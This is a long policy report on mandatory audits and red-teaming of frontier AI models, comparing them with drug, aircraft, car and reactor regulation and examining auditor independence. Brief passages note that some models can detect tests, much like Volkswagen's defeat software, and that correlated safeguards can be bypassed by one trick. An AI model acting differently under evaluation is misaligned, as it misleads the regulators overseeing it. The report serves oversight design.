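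An audit doesn't need to achieve much to be worth its cost. Suppose one costs $5 million, which is 1% of revenue for the smallest company Illinois covers. At $13 million a life, the figure used earlier for Heron, it pays for itself by preventing an expected loss of about 0.4 lives a year. For an accident that would kill 1,000 people, that means reducing the yearly chance by about 1 in 2,600. Nobody can measure a change that small, but it doesn't seem unreasonable to hope for one from an audit that finds broken safeguards.

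The need for compulsion is less certain because of the White House accord. If all six signatories published thorough reports in 2027, it would be harder to argue that the law needed to compel them. But the accord doesn't cover other developers, which is a good enough reason to legislate without waiting to see whether it fails.

The Illinois audit easily meets the condition of least infringement because the company keeps so much control over its documents. A version that gave officials the unredacted report would be slightly more intrusive but probably more effective, so by Allen and Selgelid's point about unequal policies, the condition gives no reason to prefer the weaker version.

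As for public justification, legislators debated and passed the act openly. The remaining risk is that the public will take a clean compliance report as evidence that the model is safe.

#### Red-teaming before release

Red-teaming targets the danger more directly. A competent team might well try the laboratory steps that Heron's own test left out, though how much a clean result would prove is a separate and difficult question. But if the developer could ignore the findings, the mandate would look uncomfortably like the early proposals to test pregnant women for HIV, which were made when there was no remedy to offer. The difference is that a remedy would exist here, but nobody would be required to use it.

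The cost is mostly delay. Take a company with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, and suppose that a new model would raise that by a tenth. Two weeks of waiting would cost it about $260 million in sales, the equivalent of 20 lives at the same $13 million. To justify the delay, testing would have to reduce the chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by two percentage points, which is a lot to ask. For an attack that kills a million, a reduction of 1 in 50,000 would be enough. (Lost sales are only a rough measure, since some customers would simply buy later, while others would miss something useful in the meantime.)

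Proportionality depends on the model. Two weeks is easy to defend for a model that might help with a pandemic, but hard for a small chatbot update. Childress and colleagues prefer selective screening to universal screening when both would reach the goal. A mandate triggered by new dangerous abilities would fit that preference better than one covering every release, though each model would first need a quick check for those abilities.

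The strongest challenge to the claim that compulsion is necessary comes from the voluntary testing that the American and British institutes already do. A mandate adds little if every leading developer already cooperates fully. But if some refuse, or hand over a model two days before launch, voluntary testing isn't as effective as compulsory testing and so can't rule it out. Governments and developers hold most of the evidence that would settle this, and a published list of refusals would help more than further argument about the ethics of compulsion.

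A milder law could stop developers from punishing outsiders who test their public models. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* summarises a 2024 review of seven developers, which found that none offered comprehensive protection for such research. Companies often blocked it through their terms of service or suspended researchers who reported flaws. A ban on retaliation would be less intrusive than compulsory access and seems worth having anyway. But it would help mainly after a model's release, so it can't replace a test meant to find the danger beforehand. Allen and Selgelid also argue that the rule to choose the least intrusive policy applies only when a government will adopt just one policy for one specific goal. A government could protect independent researchers, require audits and also test the most dangerous models early.

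The line between voluntary and compulsory testing isn't always clear. Allen and Selgelid imagine a tax of 1,000,000% on sugary drinks, which would in practice be a ban. Similarly, a "voluntary" federal review that no company with government contracts dares to refuse may restrict developers more than a legal duty backed by a $1 million fine. How far a policy infringes a company's freedom depends on what happens to companies that refuse.

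Whether red-teaming intrudes as little as possible depends on its design. Testers could work on the company's own secure computers and examine only the model's dangerous abilities, not its training methods. A government would fail the condition if it demanded a copy of the weights when remote access would work as well.

Officials can't publish everything about a test for biological weapons risks, but they can publish who must be tested, for which dangers, how long testing may take and what happens after a bad result. A compulsory scheme with unpublished rules would fail the condition of public justification, however good the tests were.

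## Drugs, aircraft, cars and reactors: how other industries are tested

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist whose research underlies modern AI, wants AI models to go through an approval system like the one for new medicines (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), says Hinton told a podcast in October that a drug company must first convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which takes about a billion dollars' worth of work. He said AI companies should have to do at least as much. In July, the White House's departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, had ruled out formal licensing (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026).

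Companies that make drugs, aircraft, cars and reactors mostly test their own products. The law gives someone else the power to check the results, refuse the product or take it off the market. The FDA does very little testing itself, though supporters and opponents of compulsory AI testing both use it as shorthand for strict government testing.

| | Who runs the tests | Main standard | Approval before sale or use? | Who can stop the product | Failure that changed the rules |
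|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, US | the company and its contractors | benefits outweigh risks for a stated use | yes | FDA | Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937; thalidomide, 1961 |
| Airliners, US | the manufacturer | detailed airworthiness rules | yes | Federal Aviation Administration | 737 MAX crashes, 2018–19 |
| Car safety, US | the manufacturer | federal safety standards | no | the road safety agency, by ordering a recall | rising road deaths in the 1960s |
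| Cars, EU | an approved laboratory, or the manufacturer with the laboratory watching | EU technical rules | yes | national authorities and, since 2020, the European Commission | Volkswagen, 2015 |
| Reactors, US | the operator and its suppliers | a safety analysis, with numerical risk goals | yes, normally before construction | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Three Mile Island, 1979 |

### Drugs

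A company with a new drug first tests it in the laboratory and on animals. It then needs the FDA's permission to test the drug on people, as the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* explains. These trials usually have three phases. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, gives typical sizes: fewer than 100 people in the first phase, up to several hundred in the second and up to 3,000 in the third, which can last four years. The FDA's drug centre "doesn't actually test drugs itself", according to the agency's *Development & Approval Process*. The company sends in its results, and FDA doctors, statisticians and chemists decide whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

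The FDA can reject the design of a trial before it begins, inspect the company's records and ask for further studies if the results are weak. It also inspects the factory and warns applicants that a factory that is not ready for inspection can delay approval.

If the company behind Heron had needed this kind of permission, it would have had to submit its biological weapons test to a regulator before running it. A competent reviewer would have asked why the hardest laboratory steps were missing, and the company would have had to add them. No outsider would have needed access to the model. The drug precedent therefore supports giving regulators power over the design of safety tests and the release of models, but it doesn't support outside red-teaming without further argument.

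Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that drug approval works partly because trials are hard to hide. Hospitals, ethics committees, patients and outside statisticians all take part. An AI company can run a test 20 times on its own computers and report only the result it likes best. Outside testers could act as witnesses, as hospitals do in drug trials.

The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that regulators approve the most capable models before release, and that third-party audits form part of the process. The institute uses the FDA as its example, but notes that for the riskiest medical devices the FDA relies on its own reviewers rather than private auditors, who may have a profit motive.

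#### From the elixir to thalidomide

In 1937 the American company Massengill dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed more than 100 people. The company had broken the law only by using the word "elixir", which was reserved for medicines containing ethanol (The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*). A year later, Congress required companies to show officials evidence of safety before selling a new drug. According to an FDA history, the 1938 law did not specify which tests companies had to run, though officials could block a drug or demand more data.

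Under that law, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within a fixed period. When a manufacturer applied in 1960 to sell the sedative thalidomide, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for more evidence until doctors abroad discovered that the drug damaged unborn children. It caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide. Kelsey kept it out of American pharmacies, but about 20,000 Americans took it in an unregulated trial, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

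The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 dealt with both weaknesses. Companies now had to wait for FDA approval, and the agency gained more control over trials. Companies also had to prove that a drug worked, using "adequate and well-controlled studies". Robert Temple, a longtime FDA official, calls this "a revolutionary requirement" in an agency account of the period.

#### Why companies cooperate, and when they stop

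Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug companies mostly behave well with the FDA because they need it to approve their future drugs. The newest drugs earn the most, partly because of patents, so even a profitable company wants to keep a good reputation with the agency. AI developers also release new models frequently and earn much of their money from the latest ones, so a regulator's power to approve releases might influence them more than the fines in Illinois would.

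This influence weakens once the FDA has approved a drug. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for new drugs that the agency approved in 2008. Five years later, they had fulfilled only 26 of those promises, according to research that Carpenter and Ezell cite. That is discouraging for any AI law that would let developers release a model early in return for a promise to study its effects later.

### Aircraft

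The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate to approve an airliner's design, and then a production certificate to approve the factory's ability to build copies. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses these certificates as one model for licensing frontier AI. The manufacturer runs most of the tests. Many of the people who check the results for the FAA work for the manufacturer, because the law lets the agency delegate this work to them.

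Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development, and some of the FAA engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not know this. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds.

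By then the FAA had delegated so much that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, according to Brundage and colleagues. In surveys of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, 39% reported "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, and managers may not interfere with their work. The act also limits delegation of the certification of safety-critical features and strengthens protection for whistleblowers. Congress kept delegation, probably because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the government struggles to match their salaries.

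Brundage and colleagues conclude that AI auditors must be independent of developers. The crashes are good evidence for that, but commercial flying became very safe over decades when the FAA delegated a great deal of the checking to manufacturers. A more cautious reading is that insiders can do much of the checking if someone outside understands the product well enough to notice a bad assumption. An AI regulator that could read only the developer's summary would be much like the FAA engineers who didn't know how powerful the software had become.

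Certifying an aircraft's design also does not guarantee that each aircraft is built correctly. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. The design was sound, but workers had left out the bolts that should have held the panel in place. AI developers mostly avoid this problem because copies of a model are exact, though a company can still attach the wrong safeguards to a copy. But any flaw in the approved model will be in every copy.

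### Cars

In the United States, a carmaker certifies that its own cars meet federal safety standards and starts selling them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration later buys some of the cars, tests them and can order a recall. In Europe, a carmaker needs type approval from a national authority before it can sell its cars. An approved laboratory runs or watches the tests, and approval in one EU country is valid in all of them.

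Emissions are an exception to the American approach. A new model needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which relies mostly on the manufacturer's own measurements. Volkswagen therefore had to pass official checks in both the United States and Europe, and it cheated to pass them.

Regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves during the test, and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen put such software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

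Researchers at West Virginia University found the gap between laboratory and road emissions almost by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, had commissioned them in the hope of showing that diesels could be clean. The researchers fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

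The researchers published their results in May 2014, and for more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical faults. It confessed in September 2015, after American regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels until it explained the readings. Outsiders found the problem, but Volkswagen told the truth only under pressure from a regulator that could block its next product. This fits what Carpenter and Ezell say about drug companies.

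European approval was less strict than it had looked beside American self-certification. A laboratory took part before sale, but it followed a predictable test on a car that the manufacturer had prepared. Many carmakers that weren't accused of Volkswagen's fraud also had diesels that polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. Since 2017, new types of car have had to pass a test on real roads as well. EU rules in force since 2020 require national authorities to check at least one car already on sale for every 40,000 new registrations. The rules also let the Commission order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

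For AI, the simplest equivalent would be for an examiner to open an ordinary customer account and test the public model without telling the company. This would show whether the company had given its official examiners a safer version. It wouldn't reveal everything, since a customer can't switch off the safeguards or look inside the model. AI is also harder to test because some models can detect tests without having been programmed to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to add that ability deliberately.

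### Reactors

An American company that wants to run a nuclear power plant must persuade the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the plant will be safe. Traditionally it must do this twice, first to get a construction permit and then to get an operating licence. Its safety analysis describes what could go wrong and how the plant would respond. Other countries, including Britain, call such a document a safety case, meaning an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. After the NRC grants a licence, its inspectors work at the plant full-time.

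The NRC has also quantified how safe a reactor should be. Under its 1986 goals, a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of accidental death. An American's yearly risk of dying in an accident was then about 1 in 2,000, so a reactor could add at most about 1 in 2 million. The NRC's working target is at most one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation, or one a century across 100 reactors.

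Engineers can't watch a reactor for 10,000 years to see how often it fails, so they estimate the risk from the failure rates of its parts. If a cooling system and its backup each fail 1 in 100 times they are needed, both will fail about 1 time in 10,000. But this holds only if the failures are independent. At Fukushima in 2011, the earthquake that cut the plant off from the electricity grid also caused the tsunami that flooded the backup generators.

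The world's power reactors have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At the American target rate, about two cores would have been damaged in that time, but Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima account for five. The comparison is rough because the target did not apply in the Soviet Union or Japan and some of the designs were old. It is still a good reason to be suspicious of very low accident probabilities in a safety case.

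To make a safety case, the company would have to argue that a novice could not use Heron to make a biological weapon, and Heron's test score alone would not be enough. The company would carry the burden of proof, as a drug company does.

Some recent proposals would apply this method before a model exists. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* proposes that developers justify releasing a model before they start developing it. That seems premature, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it has been trained. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes phasing in the requirements. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment for each one, and perhaps eventually need approval. The assessment would cover the model's expected abilities, the company's security and its plans for testing. A second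 decision before release would then resemble the reactor's operating licence.

### Where the comparisons fail

**A general-purpose model has no fixed use.** The FDA approves a drug for particular patients with a particular condition, so it can weigh the benefits and risks for them. Heron might tutor a child, write software and help a terrorist. The AI Now Institute (2024) argues that FDA-style review works best for specific applications of AI, and that nobody can list in advance all the harms a general-purpose model might cause.

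But an examiner doesn't need a full list of a model's uses. American frontier laws already concentrate on a few catastrophic dangers, and an examiner could test for those whatever else the model does. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes adding a second approval for high-risk uses, involving regulators that know the field. A medical regulator could then assess Heron as a diagnostic tool, while the first examiner tested for biological weapons risks. Drug regulation already tolerates some uncertainty about uses, since doctors may prescribe approved drugs for unapproved ones, though doctors are trained and licensed, unlike most chatbot users.

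**An AI model can change the week after its approval.** Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. A developer might retrain the model, give it new tools or change its safeguards. Carpenter and Ezell add that other companies can also modify a model, which makes it hard to say when the model has become a new product.

The FDA partly addresses this problem for medical software by letting a company agree in advance which changes it may make without fresh approval, though a new use still needs approval. Under a similar rule, Heron's maker might be free to change the tone of the model's answers but have to return for testing before training it further in biology. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit finding should lapse automatically when one of its main assumptions stops being true.

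Many small changes can add up to a different product. Some medical devices reach the market because they resemble an approved device, which itself resembled an earlier one. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes how successive generations can drift away from the approved use. The 737 MAX was legally an update of a design the FAA first certified in 1967. The exception in Europe's Code of Practice for models as safe as their predecessors carries the same risk. Comparing each new model with the last one that outsiders fully tested would reduce this drift.

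**There is no agreed way to measure a model's danger.** Doctors know that many drugs can harm the liver, and blood tests and decades of statistics show how often it happens. Carpenter and Ezell argue that some AI risks can't be assigned a probability, and that there may be others nobody has imagined.

A regulator can sometimes set safety rules without estimating probabilities. Laboratories that handle pathogens follow four biosafety levels, with stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes similar levels for AI, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Government agencies would publish the levels and the safeguards for each within six months, which is very optimistic. Independent examiners working inside the companies would then check those safeguards. Even a rough scale that applies to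 every company would be better than a threshold of 50 that Heron's maker chose for itself.

**AI has had few serious accidents to learn from.** Aviation investigators have a century of crashes to study, but no AI model has caused a disaster on the scale that frontier laws are meant to prevent, so examiners have no record to check their predictions against. Reactor engineers also had few accidents to study in the 1950s. They later worked around this by studying how often pumps and valves failed, but a language model has no parts with known failure rates. Near misses can fill some of the gap, and Brundage and colleagues recommend learning from them. That requires companies to report events like the Hugging Face breach even when nobody gets hurt.

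A dangerous weakness in Heron would exist in every copy from the first day, whereas a badly made batch of pills harms only the people who take it. Anyone who found a way past Heron's safeguards could also post it online. Cars and aircraft offer some precedent, since Volkswagen's software was in millions of cars and regulators grounded every 737 MAX after the second crash. A developer can withdraw a model much faster than Volkswagen could recall a car, if the model runs on the developer's own computers.

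Copying also makes it harder to calculate how much protection a backup adds. Suppose one filter stops 99 of every 100 dangerous requests to Heron, and a second model checks whatever gets through. If the second also stops 99 in 100, only 1 dangerous request in 10,000 should succeed. But if the developer built both from the same model, a trick that gets past one may well get past the other, and close to 1 in 100 could succeed. An examiner should therefore test the safeguards together rather than multiply their separate failure rates.

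**An AI model may be dangerous before it is on sale.** Carpenter and Ezell observe that a failed drug on a company's shelf is unlikely to hurt anyone. An unreleased model can be stolen, or can cause trouble while employees are testing it. But drug regulation faced a similar problem, and the 1962 drug law tightened control over trials as well as sales. An AI law could likewise cover internal use, as the draft SAFE AI Act would.

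### Regulators that began without good standards

In most of these industries, regulation began before the science of testing was ready, and opponents of compulsory testing can fairly say that it isn't ready for AI. Carpenter and Ezell point out that federal drug law began in 1906 with powers to act against products already on sale. Officials later gained the power to block new drugs, and held it for 24 years before the law required well-controlled studies. The United States was licensing commercial reactors by the late 1950s, almost 30 years before the NRC adopted its numerical safety goals.

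Regulation also helped to create better standards. Companies had to produce evidence, and officials learned which evidence was useful and wrote the next rules accordingly. Carpenter and Ezell describe how Europe, which once had weaker drug rules than the United States, moved towards the American approach. This is mildly encouraging for a country worried that others won't match its strict AI rules, though AI, unlike drugs, could give a foreign government a military advantage.

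Early regulators could make up for their ignorance with caution. They kept the first human trials small and put reactors far from cities or inside strong containment buildings. An AI regulator that doubted its own tests could similarly insist on a staged release or tighter security. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* claims that AI approval would "necessarily" be more flexible than earlier systems. That seems too hopeful, because flexibility depends on having enough competent staff to change the rules sensibly. The Ada Lovelace Institute put the FDA's staff at about 18,000 and its budget at $8 billion. Britain's nuclear regulator had about 700 people, but it also had far fewer products to examine.

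The institute also notes that approval can reduce competition, because clinical trials costing tens of millions of dollars favour large firms. A small AI developer might struggle to pay for the same examination as OpenAI, so the institute suggests lighter requirements for small companies with few users. This works for harms that grow with the number of customers but badly for biological weapons, since even a start-up with 500 users could have one who would use its model to help make them.

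Congress tightened drug regulation in 1938 and 1962, both times only after a disaster. Carpenter and Ezell favour learning from lighter rules first, but acknowledge that the worst AI risks might be hard to recover from. If so, waiting for an AI disaster like Elixir Sulfanilamide would be a poor way to find out which tests a law should require.

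## Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Illinois act forbids financial stakes between a developer and its auditor, and fees that depend on the result. But the developer still picks the auditor, pays it and can hire a different one the next year. Other industries have used this arrangement for decades, and their auditors are often formally independent of their clients but have good reason to please them.

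### What independence consists of

An auditor's independence depends on who selects it, pays it and can dismiss it. It also depends on whether the auditor does other business with the client and whether staff move between the two.

Suppose an audit firm earns $1 million a year in profit from auditing the company behind Heron, and expects to keep the contract for ten years. It owns no shares in the company and gets the same fee whatever it reports. If an honest but harsh report would raise its chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, issuing that report would still cost the firm about $4 million in expected profit.

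An audit firm with many clients depends less on each of them. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, according to Brundage and colleagues. Such a limit would be hard to apply to frontier AI, because an auditor whose only clients were six developers paying equal fees would get about 17% of its income from each.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that an AI developer can also punish an examiner by withdrawing access to its models, without dismissing anyone.

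An auditor's other business with a developer creates a different problem, because a firm that helped to design a company's safety controls will be reluctant to call them useless. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives this example and points out that the White House accord doesn't define who may assess the signatories or what independence requires. Desai's company sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave out these definitions.

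METR, which helped to investigate the Hugging Face breach, is more independent of AI developers financially than personally. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that METR has said it takes no funding from frontier developers. But one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

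None of this shows that METR softened a finding, and a rule against all such ties would exclude many of the people who understand the models. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors own no shares in the developer and that recent employees do only narrow technical jobs on an audit. They also suggest a public register of everyone's affiliations and financial stakes.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

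The best evidence that these arrangements change what auditors report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for a false report.

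Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, while doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. An auditor at A-LIGN, a firm that sells technology audits, warns in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that careless auditors can undercut careful ones, as apparently happened in Gujarat.

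*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, run with the regulator at 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

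Late in the second year, the engineers also checked plants under the old system. About 56% of the engineers' readings were within the legal limit, but the auditors had reported about 85%. The auditors had therefore reported roughly two-thirds fewer violations than the engineers found. Results just below the limit were especially common in the auditors' reports. For particles in smoke, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

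Under the new system, the gap between reported and measured compliance shrank from 29 readings in 100 to about five. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement didn't come simply from more honest firms volunteering.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. The clearest drop was in water pollution, and it came mostly from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme polluters. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group inflate the estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped.

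Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but the researchers did not randomise that part.

#### What carries over to AI

The same firm reported differently depending on who had hired it, which is the finding most relevant to AI. Gujarat already had certified auditors, compulsory rotation and the threat of losing a certificate, but those safeguards weren't enough to prevent it.

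Repeat checks would work well for parts of a compliance audit. A second auditor could look at the same records and confirm that the company tested the right version of Heron before its release. But two honest examiners might disagree about whether the test was hard enough, because that is a matter of judgement. Paying them to agree would encourage each to guess what the other would write.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever hires the auditor secretly changes something and checks whether the auditor reports it. An AI regulator could arrange for a developer to remove some test records, or to weaken a safeguard on a copy of a model that no customer uses. An auditor that missed the change would have to explain why.

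Because there are few AI developers, random repeat checks are less reliable, but checking every audit is cheaper. If a regulator gave each of six yearly audits a 20% chance of a repeat check, it would check none of them in about one year out of four, but it could easily afford to check all six. Randomly assigning auditors is harder to copy, because Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while an AI regulator might have only two or three capable firms to choose from.

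The plants also had much more reason to fear an honest report than an AI developer facing a $1 million fine does, because the regulator sometimes cut off a polluter's electricity.

### Company accounts after Enron

American companies that sell shares to the public have had to pay for outside audits since the 1930s. Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that it kept out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen's staff had permanent offices in Enron's building, and Enron had hired several of their former colleagues. When one Andersen partner objected to Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took the partner off the work.

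A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then the firm had lost its clients.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Independent members of a company's board, rather than its managers, now choose the auditor. The auditor can't sell most kinds of consulting to the same client, and the partner in charge of the audit must change every five years. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them. A levy, mostly on listed companies, funds the PCAOB. But each company still pays its own auditor and may keep the same firm for decades. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of compulsory rotation of auditors, but Congress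 did not adopt it.

The evidence that audits improved is encouraging but incomplete. In a 2016 paper, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom could not be inspected because their governments refused to let the board's inspectors in. Auditors who could face an inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. This suggests that inspection makes auditors more willing to deliver bad news.

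In 2023 inspectors still judged that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed, though inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits. Staff moving from the overseer to audit firms can also cause problems. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 after former PCAOB employees helped it learn which of its audits would be inspected.

Research on credit ratings suggests that having clients pay the firms that assess them remains a problem. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

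### Platform audits in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer precedent for AI. Under Article 37, very large online platforms and search engines must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the act. Zornetta (2026) explains that critics had long dismissed platforms' own transparency reports as public relations, and outsiders had no good way to verify them.

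Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that three of the big accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of them. X was the only service to receive any negative opinions on the act's central duties, which are to assess and reduce the platform's risks to society. KPMG counts adverse or qualified overall opinions for 18 of the 19 services, but a platform can get a negative overall opinion for failing one narrow duty. KPMG also sells these audits, so it has an interest in showing that they find problems.

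*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that auditors had often avoided the hard questions. EY's contract with Meta ruled out "opinions of legal interpretation", so EY relied on Facebook's own definitions of vague terms, such as 72 hours for "timely" handling of complaints. EY also gave no conclusion on 14 provisions because the European Commission was investigating Facebook. In its audit of YouTube, it gave no opinion on the design of the algorithms. An auditor who worked this way would have accepted the company's choice of test for Heron.

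The auditors had some excuse. The risk duties were new and vague, and an auditor whose opinion later clashed with the Commission's might face legal trouble. The reports also revealed the platforms' internal definitions, which regulators and critics can now challenge.

FTI Consulting, which audited X, was bolder and reached conclusions despite an open investigation. It found basic gaps in how X assessed its risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these points, citing the investigation among other reasons, and then hired BDO for the second round. BDO gave no conclusion on anything the Commission was investigating. Albert suspects that X wanted a more deferential auditor. X may have had other reasons, and some EU rules require companies to change auditors. But other audit firms can see that FTI was the only one to fail a platform's risk management and that it lost the client after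 a year.

An Illinois developer could replace a critical auditor in the same way. Lawmakers could at least require the developer to explain the change publicly and let the outgoing auditor respond. They could also specify that an investigation by the attorney general does not justify an auditor withholding a conclusion.

### Ways to choose and pay an AI auditor

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
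|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | quick to set up | the auditor wants to be rehired |
| Developer chooses, a common pool pays | the fee can cover the cost of proper work | the developer can still drop a critic |
| Regulator assigns, a common pool pays | leniency doesn't win the next contract | politicians may influence the choice |
| Government licenses and inspects auditors | bad work can end an auditor's business | the threat is weak if there are few auditors |

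Paying auditors from a common pool would cost large developers little. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, a levy of 0.03% would raise about $20 million a year from that company alone, enough for four audits at $5 million each. But a pool does little good if developers still choose their own auditors, because they can keep looking for a lenient one.

Having a regulator assign the auditor deals with that problem more directly. The regulator might pick a firm at random from a list of qualified ones and appoint it for three years, and the developer could object only on the grounds of a specific conflict of interest. Random selection would also limit political favouritism, which is a reasonable worry given that PBS News reported that staff at the government's own testing centre have been asked to report informally to the White House.

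The FRONTIER Act would license examiners but let developers choose among them. Gujarat's experience suggests that a licence has little effect unless somebody checks the examiners' work. Heron's auditor, for example, stood to lose $4 million by being honest. If inspectors had a one-in-five chance of catching a false report, the penalty would need to exceed $20 million to deter one. A small fine would not be enough, though the loss of every client might be.

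Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which could repeat audits and withdraw credentials. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain from a larger market. But their proposal would penalise bad auditors, and they want people from outside the AI and auditing industries to have significant representation on the body's board. A regulator may still hesitate to ban one of only three competent firms, so it also needs milder penalties.

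They also suggest that insurers could pay for audits, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. This makes sense for ordinary business losses. But the frontier laws are about catastrophic risk, and an insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion has no financial reason to care whether an accident does $2 billion or $200 billion of damage.

Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, Curi reports. Competitors have the expertise, but they also have reason to exaggerate a rival's faults and learn its secrets.

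Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular way of paying auditors because there is so little evidence comparing the options. The Gujarat experiment is a good reason to start with assigned auditors, central payment and repeat checks together. If lawmakers let developers choose their auditors, inspecting those auditors becomes much more important.

### Finding enough auditors

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, had about 15 to 20. Britain's AISI had more than 100 technical staff. Philanthropy and payments from developers generally funded private evaluators. METR avoids those payments, but even its Hugging Face inquiry relied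 on free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. If Apollo is still about the size it was in January, roughly a third of its staff will be working for one client. Apollo won the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, which is a useful protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access.

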